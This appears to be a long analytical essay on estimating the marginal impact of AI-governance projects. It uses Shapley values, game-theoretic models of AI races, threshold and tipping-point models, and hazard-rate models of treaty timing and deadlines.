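Both problems can arise in one agreement. Suppose government A will sign an AI agreement if someone can supply inspectors, and institutes B and C can each do so. All three take part. Without A there would be no agreement, so its simple counterfactual share is 100%. Without B, C would have supplied the inspectors, and vice versa, so B and C each get nothing. Yet if both institutes had stayed away, there would have been no agreement.

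The Shapley value deals with this by imagining that the parties join one at a time. It gives the credit to whichever party completes the agreement, and then averages over every possible order:

| Order of joining | Party that completes the agreement |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A completes the agreement in four of the six possible orders, and B and C complete it in one each, so their Shapley values are two thirds, one sixth and one sixth. The order in which they actually joined does not affect these values. Even if A signed last, it could not claim credit for the whole agreement because the inspectors were already there.

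### Sempere's case for Shapley values

Sempere argues that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. He describes the Shapley value as the only rule for dividing credit that satisfies a few simple conditions: the shares add up to the total, parties who contribute equally receive equal shares, a party that never adds anything receives nothing, and the credit for two undertakings together is the sum of the credit for each. He explains the last condition as indifference to order.

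He also thinks the rule leads to better decisions. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. The joint project needs both contributions, so each person's counterfactual impact is 15 if they both give to it. Since 15 is more than 10, they would each choose the joint project, although the separate projects would produce 20 units in all. Their Shapley values are 7.5 each for the joint project and 10 each for the separate ones, so using Shapley values would lead them to choose the separate projects, which produce more good.

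But counterfactual reasoning leads Alice to the joint project only if she expects Bob to choose it. If she expects him to fund a separate project, she will fund a separate one too, because her $1,000 would achieve nothing in the joint one. Parfit calls this a coordination problem, in which each person can make the best choice given what the other does and both can still end up with the worse result. His solution is for Alice to also ask whether she belongs to a group that could do better together, and to persuade the group to do it if she can. By talking to Bob, she can add 5 units without calculating anyone's share.

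### Why a share can mislead someone who has to choose

Parfit had already argued against a cruder rule, which he calls the Share-of-the-Total View. Suppose a hundred miners are trapped, and four people standing on a platform can raise the lift that saves them. Four others are ready to go, and you could save ten different people by yourself. Under this rule, joining the four counts as better, because each of the five rescuers is credited with 20 lives. But the miners would have lived without you, so joining saves no one extra and the ten people die.

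In another version, only four people are available, including you, and you could save 50 people elsewhere. Your share of the miners' rescue is 25 lives, so under the rule you should save the 50, and the hundred miners die because the other three people can't rescue them without you.

Parfit shows how to repair the rule. In the case with five rescuers, you subtract what your joining takes from the others' shares. Each of the other four shares falls from 25 lives to 20, a total loss of 20, which reduces your own share of 20 to zero. In the case with four, you add to your own 25 the 75 lives that the others can save only with your help, which makes 100. After both repairs, your share is the difference between the number of lives saved if you join and the number saved if you don't.

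Shapley values go wrong in the same way if applied mechanically. They credit each person with 20 lives when five are on the platform and 25 when four are. A defender can correctly reply that the other rescuers have already decided, so only one person still has a choice, and with a single party the Shapley value equals the counterfactual. But then the Shapley rule gives good advice here only because it has become the same as the counterfactual rule it was meant to replace.

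Elections raise the same issue. A commenter on Joey's essay imagines one that a single vote decides. The result would have changed without any one of the million winning voters, so giving each a millionth of the credit would understate her effect. Before an election, a voter's chance of being decisive is what matters. If the better candidate would bring the country $10 billion in benefits and she has a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding the result, her vote is worth $1,000 in expectation.

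If she also divided the benefit among ten million supporters, she would value her vote at a hundredth of a cent and stay at home. Advocates of Shapley values can avoid this mistake by dividing by the number of voters without also multiplying by her chance of changing the result. But an equal share of the credit is just as large when the result is already clear, even though one more vote will almost certainly change nothing.

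### Manheim's argument about cooperation

Manheim is more concerned with how organisations reason in practice. In his example, three vaccine teams together have an 87.5% chance of success, but each adds only 12.5 percentage points to that chance. If a vaccine were worth three times the cost of an attempt, each team would expect to recover only 37.5% of its cost, so none would start.

A commenter replied that 12.5% is the right figure only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. If they might not, each team's expected contribution is larger. If nobody else tries, an attempt has a 50% chance of success and returns one and a half times its cost.

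Shapley values do not solve Manheim's example either. Three attempts cost 3 and return 2.625 on average (0.875 × 3), so each team's share is a small loss and again nobody starts. Using Shapley values can also lead to too many attempts. In an example the commenters worked out together, success is worth 8, an attempt costs 2, and each team again has a 50% chance. The expected gain is 2 from one or two attempts, but only 1 from three. Each of the three teams would still have a positive share, so all of them would go ahead if they compared that share only with doing nothing. The teams would do better to agree how many attempts are worth making, and then decide who makes them.

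Manheim's stronger point is that funders deal with each other repeatedly. He criticises the charity evaluator GiveWell for treating its money as wasted to the extent that the Global Fund, a large health funder, spends less because of it. If each funder prefers the other to pay, both will hold back. For example, two foundations that want better inspection methods for AI could delay the research by a year if each waits for the other to fund it, correctly believing that its own grant is replaceable.

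In the discussion, Manheim conceded that Shapley values are the wrong tool for these decisions and edited his essay. He did not accept that people should simply model counterfactuals better, because that advice only amounts to telling them to get the right answer. He is right that an estimate that treats other funders' behaviour as fixed will be wrong if they are watching and responding. But such an estimate is an incomplete counterfactual, and the two foundations could correct it by telling each other their plans.

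### Which rule to use

Someone choosing should therefore compare what would happen under each option, including how others would react. If those others are open to persuasion, she should also compare joint plans.

Sharing credit afterwards is a different task, because the outcome is already fixed. If two institutes had both developed a working inspection method, a prize committee that rewarded only counterfactual impact would give them nothing, which seems unfair and would discourage others from similar work. Shapley values would split the credit equally between them. They also suit partners who want to divide the cost of a joint project in proportion to what each contributes.

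Even then, the shares depend on how an analyst counts the parties. If a treaty needs one campaign and one government, each gets half the credit. If the analyst counts the president and the Senate separately, because the treaty needs both, the campaign's share falls to a third. In Sempere's example, a charity reminds people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one party, but only about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies.

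Côté and Steuwer add that nobody has enough information to calculate the shares in the cases where they would be most useful. The calculation requires the value of every possible coalition. Ten groups can form 1,023 coalitions, and for an AI treaty an analyst would have to guess what almost all of them could have achieved.

Splitting credit into shares can also create bad incentives. If donors paid according to Shapley values, a fifth rescuer could earn as much as each of the other four by stepping onto a platform that did not need him. Groups would have a reason to join campaigns that were already going to succeed.

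### When several groups claim the whole effect

Joey worries that organisations already claim too much credit in total. If five organisations were each necessary for a success and each takes full credit, together they claim 500% of it. In his example, four organisations each spend $500 recruiting the same donor, who then gives $1,000. Each reports raising two dollars for every dollar spent, but together they have spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

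All four reports can be true, but it would be a mistake to add them up or to fund every organisation based only on its own report. Suppose an institute spends $6 million on inspection methods and a campaign spends $6 million on lobbying. Together they raise the chance of a treaty by 10 percentage points, and neither achieves anything without the other. Each can correctly report a cost of $0.6 million per point. A donor willing to pay up to $1 million per point would fund either, but if she pays for both, each point costs her $1.2 million.

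Her best choice depends on what the institute will do without her. If it has already finished its research, the campaign costs only $0.6 million per point, and she should fund it. If the institute will start work only because she has funded the campaign, she should count its $6 million as a cost of her decision, unless that money would otherwise have done no good.

Dividing credit equally would not solve this problem. Another commenter on Joey's essay imagines 100 groups working for a policy change that any 50 of them could have secured. Each group would get 1% of the credit, although the policy would have changed even if any one of them had stayed out. To judge a group's claim, a donor needs to know which other groups' work it assumes. She can use a claim like "Ten points, provided that the institute finishes its research" because she can check with the institute.

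## Why does the way actors coordinate change the size of the effect?

Companies and governments decide whether to accept limits on AI partly by guessing what the others will do, so a campaign that persuades twice as many people does not usually double the chance of an agreement. A large effort may change no one's decision, even though a small one can occasionally change them all. How much a project adds depends on what is stopping the parties from agreeing.

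### Two reasons for racing

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to slow down or race. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, describes two situations in which both may race even though both would prefer that neither did. The table gives one developer's gain, in arbitrary units, from each combination of choices.

| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
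| Both slow down | 3 | 10 |
| It races and the other slows down | 5 | 2 |
| It slows down and the other races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma is a thought experiment about two prisoners who must each decide whether to betray the other. Researchers at the American policy institute RAND developed it in the 1950s, according to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). In this game, a developer scores higher by racing, whatever the other developer does. It gets 5 rather than 3 if the other slows down, and 1 rather than 0 if the other races.

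The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. In this game, each developer does best by doing what the other does. The figures in that column come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), which calls the game a trust dilemma and applies it to states that could build superintelligence.

In a stag hunt, reassurance can be enough to get a developer to slow down. A developer that thinks the other will slow down with probability p expects 10p from slowing down and 1 + p from racing, so it should slow down once p exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. If joint restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, it would need to be more than 50% sure. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the more both sides gain from restraint, the less reliable the checks on an agreement need to be.

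This also means that reassurance changes the developer's decision only if it pushes the developer's confidence past the required level. If the developer needs to be 50% sure, a project that raises its confidence from 45% to 52% changes the decision, while one that raises it from 10% to 45% does not, even though that increase is five times as large.

In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance does not help, because a developer that is certain the other will slow down still gains by racing. Someone has to change the payoffs, for example by penalizing racing. A penalty of more than 2 units would make slowing down the better choice whatever the other developer does. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the penalty would have to exceed 4 units.

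Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections alone don't change the payoffs. Inspections help by letting each side see the other cheating and respond. In a prisoner's dilemma, this deters cheating only if the response makes the cheater lose more than it gained before anyone noticed.

Unlike information about the other side's intentions, information about danger can change the payoffs. If a developer comes to believe that racing could destroy it too, it expects to gain less from racing alone. Once that gain drops from 5 to below 3, with the other figures unchanged, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. ControlAI's briefings on extinction aim to change payoffs in this way, while talks between American and Chinese officials can also change what each government expects of the other.

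### Thresholds and chain reactions

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modeled a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person joins in. He imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

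If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, one person breaks a window and the riot ends there, because nobody else will join a lone rioter.

One actor can therefore decide the outcome, and nobody could have predicted it from average opinion. The average threshold is 49.5 in the crowd that riots and 49.51 in the crowd that doesn't. Granovetter also warned against inferring people's attitudes from the outcome. Newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

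Such evenly spaced thresholds are artificial, but Granovetter found a similar jump when thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. No more than about six people riot until the standard deviation, a measure of spread, passes about 12.2, and then nearly everyone does.

The same could happen among AI developers. Suppose five developers would slow down once 0, 2, 2, 3 and 4 others, respectively, had done so. Only the first slows down. A project that lowers one developer's threshold from 2 to 1 leads all five to slow down. A project that lowers the most reluctant developer's threshold from 4 to 2 leads no others to slow down, although it lowers the threshold by twice as much. A donor would need to know all five thresholds to tell these projects apart, and companies have reasons to misstate theirs.

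Real people don't follow thresholds so exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups with Granovetter's bell curve at its critical spread, and let people sometimes act too early, hold back or drop out again. Without such errors, about a quarter of the groups of 100 reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With an average error rate of 3%, practically all reached it within about 25 rounds, because someone eventually filled the gap by chance. So in a large population, a project that supplies the missing person may only speed up participation that would have spread anyway.

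Small groups remained unpredictable even when their members made errors. In groups of 10, the standard deviation of participation after 100 rounds was 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when nobody made errors. There are fewer than a dozen leading AI developers, so one company's position could still matter a great deal.

### Common knowledge

A party can respond to others' willingness only if it knows about it, and private knowledge may not be enough. Suppose three developers would each slow down if they were sure the other two would. A researcher interviews them separately and tells each in confidence that the others are willing. Developer A now knows that B and C are willing, but not what the researcher told B. If B has heard nothing, it may expect A to race and therefore race too, so A still has a reason to race.

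The developers lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. A public statement can create it. If the three chief executives announce their willingness on the same stage, each hears the others and sees the others listening. An open letter with a public list of signatories can create common knowledge too, so it may change what people do even if it changes nobody's opinion.

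A public statement also works as a promise, since breaking it damages credibility. Katzke and Futerman consider this a weak form of commitment and doubt that any realistic commitment could outweigh a state's fear for its survival.

The statement may also be insincere. In their stag hunt, a state that intends to race gets 2 if the other holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so it gains if a false promise of restraint persuades the other to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the same promise could raise its payoff from 1 to 5. The endorsements of a slower pace that heads of AI companies made in September 2026 are therefore compatible with either game.

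### An experiment with committed minorities

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a determined minority can overturn an established convention. The researchers recruited 194 people online and randomly assigned them to ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members were paired at random, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. They saw only their own pair's answers and did not know how large the group was.

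Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates, who persistently used a different name. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and on average 6% of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up 25% to 31%, and at least 72% of the other participants adopted the new name. The largest minority that failed to change the name made up 21% of its group. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

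Ten groups is a small sample, and Centola and colleagues don't expect 25% to apply everywhere. In their model, the minority needed to change a convention is larger when people remember more past rounds, and slightly larger when they are attached to the old convention. The participants also had no stake in which name won, unlike a company that would profit by racing while others slowed down.

ControlAI also can't use the figure to work out how many members of the House of Commons it needs, because members vote under party discipline and a bill needs a majority however committed its supporters are. But the experiment shows that a minority can be one person short of success and still have almost no converts, so a campaign's lack of visible results is weak evidence that more effort would be wasted.

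### The same push under different conditions

Even without a sharp tipping point, the same effort can have very different effects in different political conditions. One way to model this uses log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it won't happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. A 50% chance has log-odds of 0, and a 1% chance has log-odds of about −4.6. Suppose a project adds 0.1 to the log-odds of a treaty, whatever the starting point:

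| Chance without the project | Chance with the project | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.10% | 0.10 points |
| 10% | 10.94% | 0.94 points |
| 20% | 21.65% | 1.65 points |
| 50% | 52.50% | 2.50 points |
| 90% | 90.86% | 0.86 points |
| 99% | 99.09% | 0.09 points |

The project multiplies the odds by about 1.105 in every row, but it adds about 24 times as many percentage points when the starting chance is 50% as when it is 1%. A slightly better argument can settle the matter when governments are evenly divided, but it rarely will when nearly all of them are far from agreeing.

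A donor who is unsure about the political conditions can easily overestimate a project's effect. Suppose she thinks the chance of a treaty is equally likely to be 1% or 50%, depending on conditions she can't observe. If she starts from the average, 25.5%, she will calculate that a push of 0.1 in log-odds adds 1.9 percentage points. But the project would add 0.10 points in the first case and 2.50 in the second, so she should expect 1.3 on average.

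Nobody has measured such a push for an AI treaty, and a real project might push harder in some conditions than in others. The model is still a useful check against assuming that a campaign's effect in a closely divided parliament would be the same number of points for a treaty that hardly any government wants.

### Small chances of being decisive

Most small contributions to a large decision change nothing, but they can be worth making if changing the decision would be valuable enough. The vote with a one-in-ten-million chance of deciding an election is an example.

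Such odds could arise if 100 million other people vote and a forecaster thinks the better candidate's total is equally likely to be any number from 45 million to 55 million. A tie is one of about ten million possibilities, and one more vote would break it. If polls instead put the total between 55 million and 65 million, the chance of a tie is practically zero. The value of a vote therefore depends on how close the result could be as well as on the size of the electorate.

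Legislators' signatures can work similarly. Suppose a government would seek a ban once enough legislators had signed a statement, and the number it needs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. At the start, each signature has a 1% chance of being the decisive one. If 60 signatures haven't been enough, the 61st has a 2.5% chance, because only 40 possibilities remain.

That calculation assumes that some number of signatures would be enough. If the donor initially thought there was a 50% chance that the government would never act, 60 signatures without a result should raise her estimate to about 71%. The next signature then has only a 0.7% chance of being decisive.

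Côté and Steuwer raise a related problem about benefits that come in steps. Their example is footbinding in China, which lasted for a thousand years because a family that gave it up alone would suffer. Once a large enough minority had stopped, the custom ended within a generation. The early families suffered without achieving much, while the family that took the minority past the tipping point set off the whole change. Reformers could not have worked out from earlier cases how many families had to stop, because only China had the custom.

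When it is uncertain where such a step lies, a small contribution can be worth making even though it will almost certainly fall short, because it may be the one that reaches the step. But it is worthless if there is good evidence that the step is out of reach. Suppose a campaign needs $5 million to have any effect. If gifts from other donors are equally likely to total anything from nothing to $10 million, a gift of $100,000 has a 1% chance of making the difference. If the others will give at most $3 million, the gift achieves nothing. The donor can avoid wasting the money by promising it on condition that the campaign raises the rest.

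### Which game are companies and governments in?

Researchers disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. The usual argument for racing is that if we stop, China or a rival company will build the technology anyway, and that would be worse. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* says this argument treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects the comparison. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of test scenarios, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. According to *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma, in which states arm because they fear one another, as both a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt.

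*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) works out when each pattern would appear among companies. It models two firms that care only about profit and can change how fast they develop their technology at any time, while safety research and institutions improve at a fixed rate. When the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good.

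If that risk is low enough, a firm gains by racing even when its rival keeps to the pace of safety, so slowing down together is unstable. If the risk is high enough, permanent racing is unstable, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. Between these levels, it is stable for both firms to race or for both to pace, much as in a stag hunt. In one example from this middle range, if a leader slows down until its rival catches up and the rival keeps racing, the leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Even that small loss is enough to make the leader race if it expects its rival to race.

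Secrecy matters most in the middle range, where pacing breaks down if a firm's rival takes too long to notice its lead. A firm can build such a lead by developing a model internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators with access to internal models could shorten the delay. A project to place such evaluators in AI companies could therefore determine whether pacing holds in this range. It would not produce pacing if the risk were low, and pacing could survive without it if the risk were high. Nobody has measured the risks and profits well enough to say which range today's companies are in.

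For states, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two powers that each choose to pause or race towards superintelligence. If a state that races wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both. Their formulas show how the game depends on the cost that leaders attach to losing control. In a winner-takes-all race between equal powers that know fairly well what it takes to win, the ranges are:

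| Cost of losing control, compared with the benefit of a safe win | What the states do |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt |
| More than about 8.9 times | Both pause, whatever each expects of the other |

If the loser still received 30% of the winner's benefit, the boundaries would fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. A state that is well ahead may prefer to pause while the other races to overtake it.

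If a campaign raised both governments' estimate of the cost from 1 to 2, trust could prevent a race that had been certain. Raising the estimate from 2 to 8 would reduce the trust they needed, but they would still need some.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates are rising, and cite open letters, polls and new AI safety institutes since 2023. They also cite President Biden's executive order, but President Trump revoked it, so the evidence about governments is mixed. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium, although two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

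Katzke and Futerman are more confident that the United States and China are in a stag hunt. They argue that if superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, a race to build it could provoke a war, end in loss of control, or destroy democracy in the winning country. Each state should therefore prefer that nobody builds it. But they also describe a government that sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own system and a 20% risk that China will build one if it holds back. If that government considers both outcomes equally bad, it will go ahead, so the stag hunt is a real prospect only if the 20% risk can fall.

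In work at RAND, the answer also depends on beliefs. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, combines the two games in one model and accounts for what states believe about costs and timing. Root (2026) finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of the technology.

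It is not clear that the United States and China are both racing towards superintelligence. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington so far appears to promote the idea of such a race. But Roussel and colleagues note that the head of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion in investment. If China's government has no such aim, American fears are partly mistaken, and in a stag hunt a project that corrected the mistake could have a large effect.

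A donor who can't tell which game applies can weight each project's effect in each game by how likely she thinks that game is. Suppose talks between American and Chinese officials would add 4 percentage points to the chance of a treaty in a stag hunt and nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, while work on inspections and penalties would add 1.5 points in either. The talks are the better choice only if she thinks the chance of a stag hunt is above 37.5%.

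## How does timing change the estimate?

An agreement on AI can come too late. If a system that nobody can control is already running when inspections begin, inspectors can prevent very little. Any estimate of a project's marginal impact therefore includes an assumption, stated or not, about how much time remains.

A project can bring about an agreement that would never have happened otherwise, bring forward one that was coming anyway, or delay the deadline after which an agreement would be too late, for example by slowing AI development. "Raising the chance of a treaty" could describe any of these, but their value differs. Suppose a treaty would arrive in 2033 without a campaign and in 2031 with one. If the deadline is 2040, the campaign adds two years of protection. If the deadline is 2032, the treaty arrives in time only because of the campaign. If no treaty would ever have come without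 the campaign, the gain lasts as long as the treaty does.

### The chance of an agreement before the deadline

A simple model uses two quantities. The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that governments reach an agreement, given that they haven't yet. T is the number of years until the deadline. If h stays constant, then

chance of agreement by the deadline = 1 − e^(−hT)

where e is a constant, about 2.718. The formula comes from multiplying many small chances. If h is 5% a year, the chance of an agreement on any one day is about 0.05/365. To reach the end of five years without one, governments must fail to agree on each of 1,825 days, and the chance of that is (1 − 0.05/365) multiplied by itself 1,825 times, or about 77.9%. The chance of an agreement is the remaining 22.1%.

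Suppose a campaign raises h by a tenth, from 5% to 5.5%. The table compares this with a project that leaves h unchanged but delays the deadline by a year.

| Years until the deadline | Chance with neither project | Added by raising h by a tenth | Added by one more year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.5% | 0.9 points | 4.4 points |
| 5 | 22.1% | 1.9 points | 3.8 points |
| 20 | 63.2% | 3.5 points | 1.8 points |
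| 30 | 77.7% | 3.1 points | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 99.3% | 0.3 points | 0.03 points |

The campaign adds most when the time available is about as long as the average wait for an agreement, which is 1/h, or 20 years here. If only two years are left, it has little time to make a difference, while governments will almost certainly agree without it if they have a century. An extra year is worth most when little time is left.

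In the last row, the campaign adds only 0.3 points to the chance of success, but it cuts the average wait from 20 years to about 18. Nearly all of its effect is to make the agreement happen sooner, so a donor who looks only at the chance of success will miss most of what it does.

Nobody has measured h for an AI treaty. ControlAI's 10% chance of a ban within "the next few years" implies an h of about 5.3% a year if the period is two years, and 2.1% if it is five.

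### What bringing an agreement forward is worth

In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* (2023), the philosopher Toby Ord represents the future as a curve of how good each year is, with the area under it as the total value. If all progress happens earlier by a short time δt and the end date stays fixed, the world loses δt at today's value per year, v₀, and gains δt at the value per year at the end of human history, v_τ. The total changes by about (v_τ − v₀) × δt. If v₀ is 1 and v_τ is 10, bringing everything forward by a year gains 9 units, however long the future is. By contrast, making every year better by 1 unit would gain 10,000 units over 10,000 years.

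The estimate depends on whether and when an AI treaty would have happened anyway. Ord notes that agriculture began independently in at least five parts of the world, so the people who first developed it probably only brought it forward. A project that secures an AI treaty may also only bring it forward. Suppose the risk of an irreversible catastrophe is 1% a year without a treaty and zero with one. Getting the treaty two years early avoids a risk of about 2%, and getting it fifty years early avoids about 39%.

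Ord shows in *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) that the estimate can turn negative if the end date moves too. If faster progress also brings human extinction a year closer, the world loses a year at today's value and gets nothing in return, so the 9-unit gain becomes a loss of 1. Ord's formulas cover all kinds of progress advancing together, but a campaign for a treaty faces a similar problem. If its warnings about superintelligence persuade ministers to build it sooner, the treaty and the deadline may both come a year earlier, leaving no more time between them than before.

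### Delaying the deadline

A delay helps only if diplomacy continues in the meantime. In the model, moving the deadline from five years to six adds 3.8 percentage points to the chance of an agreement. But slower AI progress might make governments less worried. If h fell from 5% to about 4.2%, the chance of an agreement would be 22.1%, the same as with the five-year deadline.

Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates how much time some current proposals would buy. Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was responding to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. If the full automation of AI research is the deadline and is five years away, Lifland's median delays have these effects in the formula:

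| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Added chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 0.6 points |
| Waiting period of 14 days, which Anthropic will try | About 2 weeks | 0.15 points |
| Starting one large training run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days | 0.02 to 0.03 points |

The estimates are very uncertain. The first assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. Still, the estimates show that a pause can last much longer than the delay it causes. If a company postpones one training run but continues its research, it loses very little time.

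Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible, partly to buy time and partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. This would raise both T and h. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and says that authoritarian states must not build AI first. If China kept going during an American pause, the deadline would hardly move, so the value of the pause depends on how China would react.

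### When the rate jumps

Political change rarely comes at a steady rate. The political scientist John Kingdon described three streams that usually run separately: the problems that have people's attention, the solutions that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. When they come together, a policy window opens, and a change previously out of reach becomes possible for a short time. Crises and elections can open such windows.

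When the rate varies from year to year, the formula still works with the sum of the yearly rates in place of hT. Four quiet years at 1% and one crisis year at 21% sum to 25%, so the chance of an agreement is again 22.1%. Raising the rate by a tenth in all four quiet years adds 0.3 percentage points to that chance, while raising it by a tenth in the crisis year alone adds 1.6. An extra quiet year before the deadline would add 0.8 points, and a second crisis year would add 14.8. A donor who assumed a constant 5% a year would therefore calculate the correct total but badly misjudge when to spend her money.

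Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) suggests that rapid progress on global AI governance may be feasible only in a crisis. A forum analysis of a possible agreement between the United States and China on training runs reaches a similar view. It estimates a chance of about 90% that such a costly agreement would first need a "risk awareness moment" among policy elites in at least one of the two countries, after which extreme measures become possible. It gives a 40% chance of serious negotiations if elites and the public in both countries have reached that point and at least ten specialists are working mainly on the agreement. It then expects a signature about four years after the moment of awareness, with a range of two to eight years.

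Another reason to distrust the constant rate is that it allows an agreement tomorrow, although negotiations can take years. If governments need at least two years to negotiate, an agreement is possible only in the last three of the five years before the deadline, and its chance falls from 22.1% to 13.9%. Lobbying that raises h by a tenth would then add 1.3 percentage points. Preparing a draft treaty and tested inspection methods would add 4.2 points if it cut the minimum to one year. With a deadline two years away, the lobbying would add nothing and the preparation would add 4.9 points.

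Elections are easier to foresee than crises. *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* (2026) predicts a brief window for American legislation after the new Congress takes office in January 2027. Before the midterm elections, many lawmakers preferred campaigning on AI to compromising on it, and they will have the same incentive once the presidential primaries approach in late 2027. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, thought the window was already open in September, when heads of AI companies endorsed a slower pace. He urged Congress to act before it adjourned. OpenAI has an interest in shaping rules that will bind it, so his date is weak evidence. Both forecasts also concern American law, which would not commit China to anything.

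### Preparing early and holding back

The case for preparing early is that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones, according to Chatham House. It recommends drafting treaties that governments can use at short notice, agreeing in advance on which risks are unacceptable, and giving AI safety institutes formal roles in responding to a crisis.

*The Pre-Positioning Problem* gives American examples. The Treasury had written a three-page proposal months before the 2008 financial collapse, and Congress built the bank rescue largely around it within days. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations nine months before the SolarWinds hack became public, and a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents drew heavily on them. Within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked political support became the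 core of the PATRIOT Act.

The essay acknowledges that all three laws grew out of relationships inside government, so they are weaker evidence of what an outside group can achieve. All three proposals also became law. To estimate how often preparation succeeds, a donor would have to count the proposals written for policy windows that never opened. The PATRIOT Act also shows that in a crisis, legislators can pass whatever proposal is ready, whether it is good or bad.

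There is also a case for waiting. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord calls people "nearsighted" about the future because the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see which work will help. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind mattered more, or that companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

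He still saw value in acting in the meantime. Changing course, training people and building a movement are worth more when done early, because their benefits accumulate. An hour of recruitment could produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

But Ord wrote in 2014, when surveyed experts gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, some 25 to 35 years away. With much less time left, specialists can see the danger more clearly, and a movement has fewer years to grow, so the advice to put off specific work is weaker in 2026 than it was then.

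Waiting for a window also has a drawback. In the example with one crisis year, a year of lobbying has about 21 times as much effect in the crisis as in a quiet year. If a group could save a year's effort and use it then, waiting would have the larger expected effect as long as the chance of a crisis before the deadline was above about 5%. But a group can save money more easily than influence. Legislators' staff will first call people they already trust, and a group can't use its savings to build years of trust in the week after an accident.

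*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes holding back on heavy regulation while building the ability to regulate later. Governments would collect information from AI companies, protect whistleblowers, learn to test models before release, and write legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Winter and Bullock argue that the institutions needed for this take a long time to build, so a government that waits for certainty may start too late. Their approach also reduces the risk of locking in a bad rule early. It still requires governments to recognise danger in time to use their new powers, and those powers would not by themselves bring China into an agreement.

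### How AI timelines can reverse a ranking

People who agree about all of this may still disagree about T. *Broad Timelines* (Ord, 2026) collects forecasts of when AI will transform the world, although each forecaster defines the event differently. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gives a median of 2030, Ord gives 2038, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, gives 2045.

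Suppose a donor treats these years as deadlines and has to choose between two projects. A campaign would immediately raise h from 5% to 5.5%. An institute would leave h at 5% for five years while it developed inspection methods and trained negotiators, then raise it to 7%.

| Deadline | Added by the campaign | Added by the institute |
|---|---|---|
| 2030, in 4 years | 1.6 points | 0 points |
| 2038, in 12 years | 3.2 points | 7.2 points |
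| 2045, in 19 years | 3.5 points | 9.4 points |

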